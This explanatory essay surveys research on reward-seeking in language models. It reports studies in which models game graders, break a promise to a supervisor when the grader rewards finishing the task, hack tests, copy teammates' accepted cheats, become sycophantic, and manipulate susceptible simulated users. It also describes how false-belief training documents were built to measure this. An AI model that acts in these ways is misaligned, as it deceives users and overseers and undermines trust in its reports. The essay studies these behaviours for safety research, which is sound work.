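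Textbook proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward don't show that a robot will learn to press its own reward button either. The proofs hold only if the learner tries every action many times, and a robot that never presses the button can't learn from experience what pressing it does. If the robot cares about trash and can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, it even has a reason not to press it.

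Turner was writing mainly about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as GRPO does, and accepted that reward could become an agent's aim in some cases. The argument doesn't rule out positive reward cycles. An agent with no concept of praise can still learn to pace a corridor if it steps back often enough in training for the praise that follows to strengthen the habit, so exploiting a reward is weak evidence that an agent wants it.

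Language models undermine one of the argument's premises. Unlike the trash robot, which has never thought about its button, a language model has read about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it writes "the grader probably checks the output format" while working on a problem and then scores well, training strengthens that thought along with the rest of its reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument had missed this possibility, and that experiments would have to show how much it matters.

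### Models that side with the grader

When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to help users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

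The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one set of documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones, while in another set the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show an AI acting on it, so that the model can't simply copy the behavior.

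The parties' preferences have to conflict. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that others shared it. A model that learned the grader liked a certain style might therefore have adopted it for the users' sake.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model's code has feature $f$ after it learns that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure is

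$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If one copy of a model uses single quotes in 70 percent of its programs when the grader prefers them, and the other copy uses them in 40 percent when the users prefer them, the gap is +30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither preference would have a gap of zero. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds to keep rates near 0 or 100 percent comparable.

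They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

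Choosing quotation marks does no harm, so they also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Beforehand, it learned either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at the following rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
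|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise but multiplied the late checkpoint's by about 68. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, promised never to use the tool, and then used it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

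The difference between the columns is more informative than any single percentage. The percentages don't show how often the original models would lie, because both sets of documents discussed promises at length and the early checkpoint became more honest after reading either one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on short Python tasks, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points before the cheating training to 86 after it for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

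This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning never makes reward an aim, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, so the result may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needs a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

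Højmark and colleagues describe tests in which the AI developer Anthropic found internal signs that its Claude Fable 5 model was reasoning about graders without writing that reasoning down. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the representation influenced the model's behavior and was not an idle by-product of training.

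### What a reward-seeking model wants

The late o3 checkpoint behaved much like a learner that treats feedback as reward, since it gave up honesty for a good score. But the score may have been only a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and their experiment can't distinguish them. More generally, a model's existing goals can change how training affects it.

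The approval that such models seek also differs from a person's praise. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study, notes that models don't seem to picture the grader as a human who approves or disapproves. In programming environments, they reason about a literal grader and search for its files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a checkpoint from late in training that answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones.

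Byrnes's hypothesis of an innate Approval Reward concerns what admired people think, so these results provide little evidence about whether a language model has anything like it. A model that disregards a user's request in order to satisfy a scoring program might also disregard the user's thanks, unless it treats the thanks as evidence about its score.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

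A behavior has to occur before training can strengthen it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into a rule for predicting how a language model will change during reinforcement learning. If a behavior occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's attempts and has an average advantage $\bar{A}$, one batch of training changes its log-weight, which determines how likely the behavior is, by

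$$\Delta\theta = k\,\pi\,\bar{A},$$

where $k$ is a constant for the training method. With the same advantage, a behavior that occurs in half of all attempts initially gains 50 times as much per batch as one that occurs in one attempt in a hundred. This favors Turner's side of the argument as long as models rarely think about graders.

Training on many kinds of task can reverse that advantage. Suppose a model has a useful habit for each kind of task, such as checking for empty lists when it sorts, and each habit appears in half of the attempts at its own task. The model also guesses what the grader wants in 1 percent of attempts at every task. If both are equally helpful and training divides its time equally among $N$ kinds of task, each habit grows in proportion to $0.5/N$ per batch on average, while guessing grows in proportion to 0.01. Each habit therefore grows five times as fast as guessing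 with ten kinds of task, at the same rate with 50, and a tenth as fast with 500.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied training has to be. In the example with the habits, a model that guessed in only 0.1 percent of attempts would need 500 kinds of task instead of 50 to reach the same balance.

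Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring what makes traits more common during training. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The same reasoning favors any strategy that works on every task, including trying to do what the user asked. If graders are accurate, varied tasks give reward-seeking no advantage over honest effort. Its advantage comes from tasks with faulty graders, where satisfying the grader scores better than doing the work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the features that make reward-seeking a plausible result of training, such as the simplicity of its goal, make several similar motives plausible too. Developers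 would find it hard to tell these motives apart by observing that a model scores well.

### Rewarding a cheat that the instructions allow

A coding model can hack its reward by, for example, making a program exit before its tests can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied how learning such hacks affects the rest of a model's behavior. They taught a model about several hacks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models.

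The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some related effects in smaller experiments, including with the open model Olmo-7b.

The researchers prevented most of this by changing the training prompt to describe reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Training still rewarded the same hacks, but the model learned something different from those rewards.

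Two other teams developed the technique in 2025. Nevan Wichers and colleagues trained models on programs that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, and added a request for such programs to the training prompts. When later prompts omitted the request, the models were less likely to write programs of this kind than models trained in the ordinary way.

In a simpler demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English, but still in capitals. The prompt already led the model to use Spanish during training, so training changed its general language habits less. The model learned to use capitals everywhere because nothing in the prompt called for them.

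The models' goals might explain this result. A model that cheats against instructions may be acting on a disregard for rules, which training then strengthens, while a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that training constrains a model's actions more tightly than its motives, so developers may be able to influence which motive the model learns even when they reward the same action.

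But the experiments changed the text of the instructions and did not independently set or measure the model's goals. The Spanish example can be explained without goals, because the model could simply have learned to write Spanish when a prompt calls for it, and to cheat when a prompt allows it. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that supports this more modest reading. It found that common interventions hid misalignment behind particular cues instead of removing it. So the evidence shows that the effect of a reward depends on context. The effect may also depend on the model's goals, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

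An experiment could separate the effect of a model's goals from the effect of its instructions. Researchers would first train two copies of a model to pursue different goals, then give both the same instructions and reward the same answers. If the copies later generalized differently, the instructions couldn't explain the difference. Researchers would still have to check that the first round of training had changed the models' goals and not merely their habits.

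### Copying a cheat after seeing it rejected

Verdicts on other models' work can also influence a model that reads them, without any change to its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI agents that shared a record of their submissions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. The instructions were not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the agent couldn't finish. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

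In the first experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, compared with 4 percent after seeing only honest work.

If agents took the verdict as a sign of what their supervisors wanted, rejecting the cheat should have discouraged them, but it did so only partly. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68 percent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. After seeing the cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway.

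Vaid suggests that agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance acts as permission, or because the cheat itself shows them how to pass. Both explanations seem to play a part. Agents copied an identical cheat much more often when the record listed it as accepted, which supports the first. Many still copied it after a rejection, which supports the second, especially since no honest program could pass the faulty test.

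The label "rejected" was also ambiguous. Under the automatic check, it usually meant that a program had failed the visible tests, as honest programs always did, so an agent could read it as a test result rather than as disapproval of cheating. The AI reviewer offered a better test of disapproval because it judged the code itself, but agents may not have understood its verdict as disapproval either.

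Some agents may have cared more about passing the tests than about the reviewer's opinion. Such an agent could still find a useful method in a rejected cheat, while an agent trying to follow the rules should see a warning. Feedback would work this way if its meaning depended on the learner's goals. However, Vaid didn't assign or measure the agents' goals, and the agents could also have copied the code simply because it was there.

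More explicit criticism reduced cheating, but its timing mattered. When the record had no labels, cheating fell to 20 percent after an honest agent sent a chat message that identified the faulty test and repeated the rule. The same message left it at 82 percent if the record had already listed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. One warning reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

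The models also differed sharply. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. All the models faced the same kind of record, so the difference must come partly from the models themselves. Vaid suggests alignment training as a possible reason.

The influence could also carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 percent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if its record had been empty. Most of the effect therefore depended on being able to read the earlier conversation, as one would expect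 when the weights stay fixed.

### Approval ratings and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's account of what went wrong said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong, but it acknowledged that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

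Adding a reward signal can change which answers training favors, even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer scores 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6. If ratings make up half, those totals are reversed, and training will favor flattery even though the main reward still scores the candid answer higher.

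Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the favorable results, and went ahead with the release. The trials had a similar weakness to the ratings, because people who enjoy flattery may respond well to a model that flatters them.

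Training could have made agreeable answers more common without giving GPT-4o any concept of a thumbs-up, just as an agent can learn to pace a corridor without any interest in praise, so this case doesn't show that the model wanted approval. The mistake was treating approval of an answer as a measure of its quality. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a job may like hearing "yes" today and regret the advice a month later.

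### Learning from what users say next

Few users press a rating button, but many react in words. They rephrase a request, complain, say thanks or ask for a shorter answer. These reactions often show what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't.

In a 2024 study, Zizhao Chen, Yoav Artzi and colleagues had people play a game in which they told a model which abstract shapes to pick. The model later reread its conversations and used the players' reactions to judge whether each of its moves had been right. It could often recognize frustration even when it had misunderstood the instruction. The share of games it completed rose from 31 to 82 percent over several rounds of training on its own judgments, with no extra labels from people.

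The game had a clear goal that players and researchers agreed on, but goals in ordinary conversations are often less clear. Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) studied feedback in real exchanges between users and chatbots. Training a model on what users said was wrong with chatbot answers improved its answers to short test questions, but not to longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of the feedback depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. If the request was vague, a complaint about the answer may reflect only that vagueness.

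In another 2025 study, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to rewrite the model's earlier answers. If a user replies "shorter, please," the method produces a shorter version and trains the model to prefer it to the original. This turns the user's reaction into a correction, so training is less likely to reinforce other ways of pleasing the user.

Training a language model directly on users' approval gives it an incentive to manipulate them. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models with simulated users who rated their conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so improved their ratings. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else, so average ratings and spot checks could easily miss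 the manipulation.

A language model trained on user feedback interprets users' words very well, but it uses what it learns to get their approval. From a few remarks, it can work out who will reward flattery or false reassurance. A model trained to infer what users want would need the same skill, and the two models could look alike in a conversation with a satisfied user.
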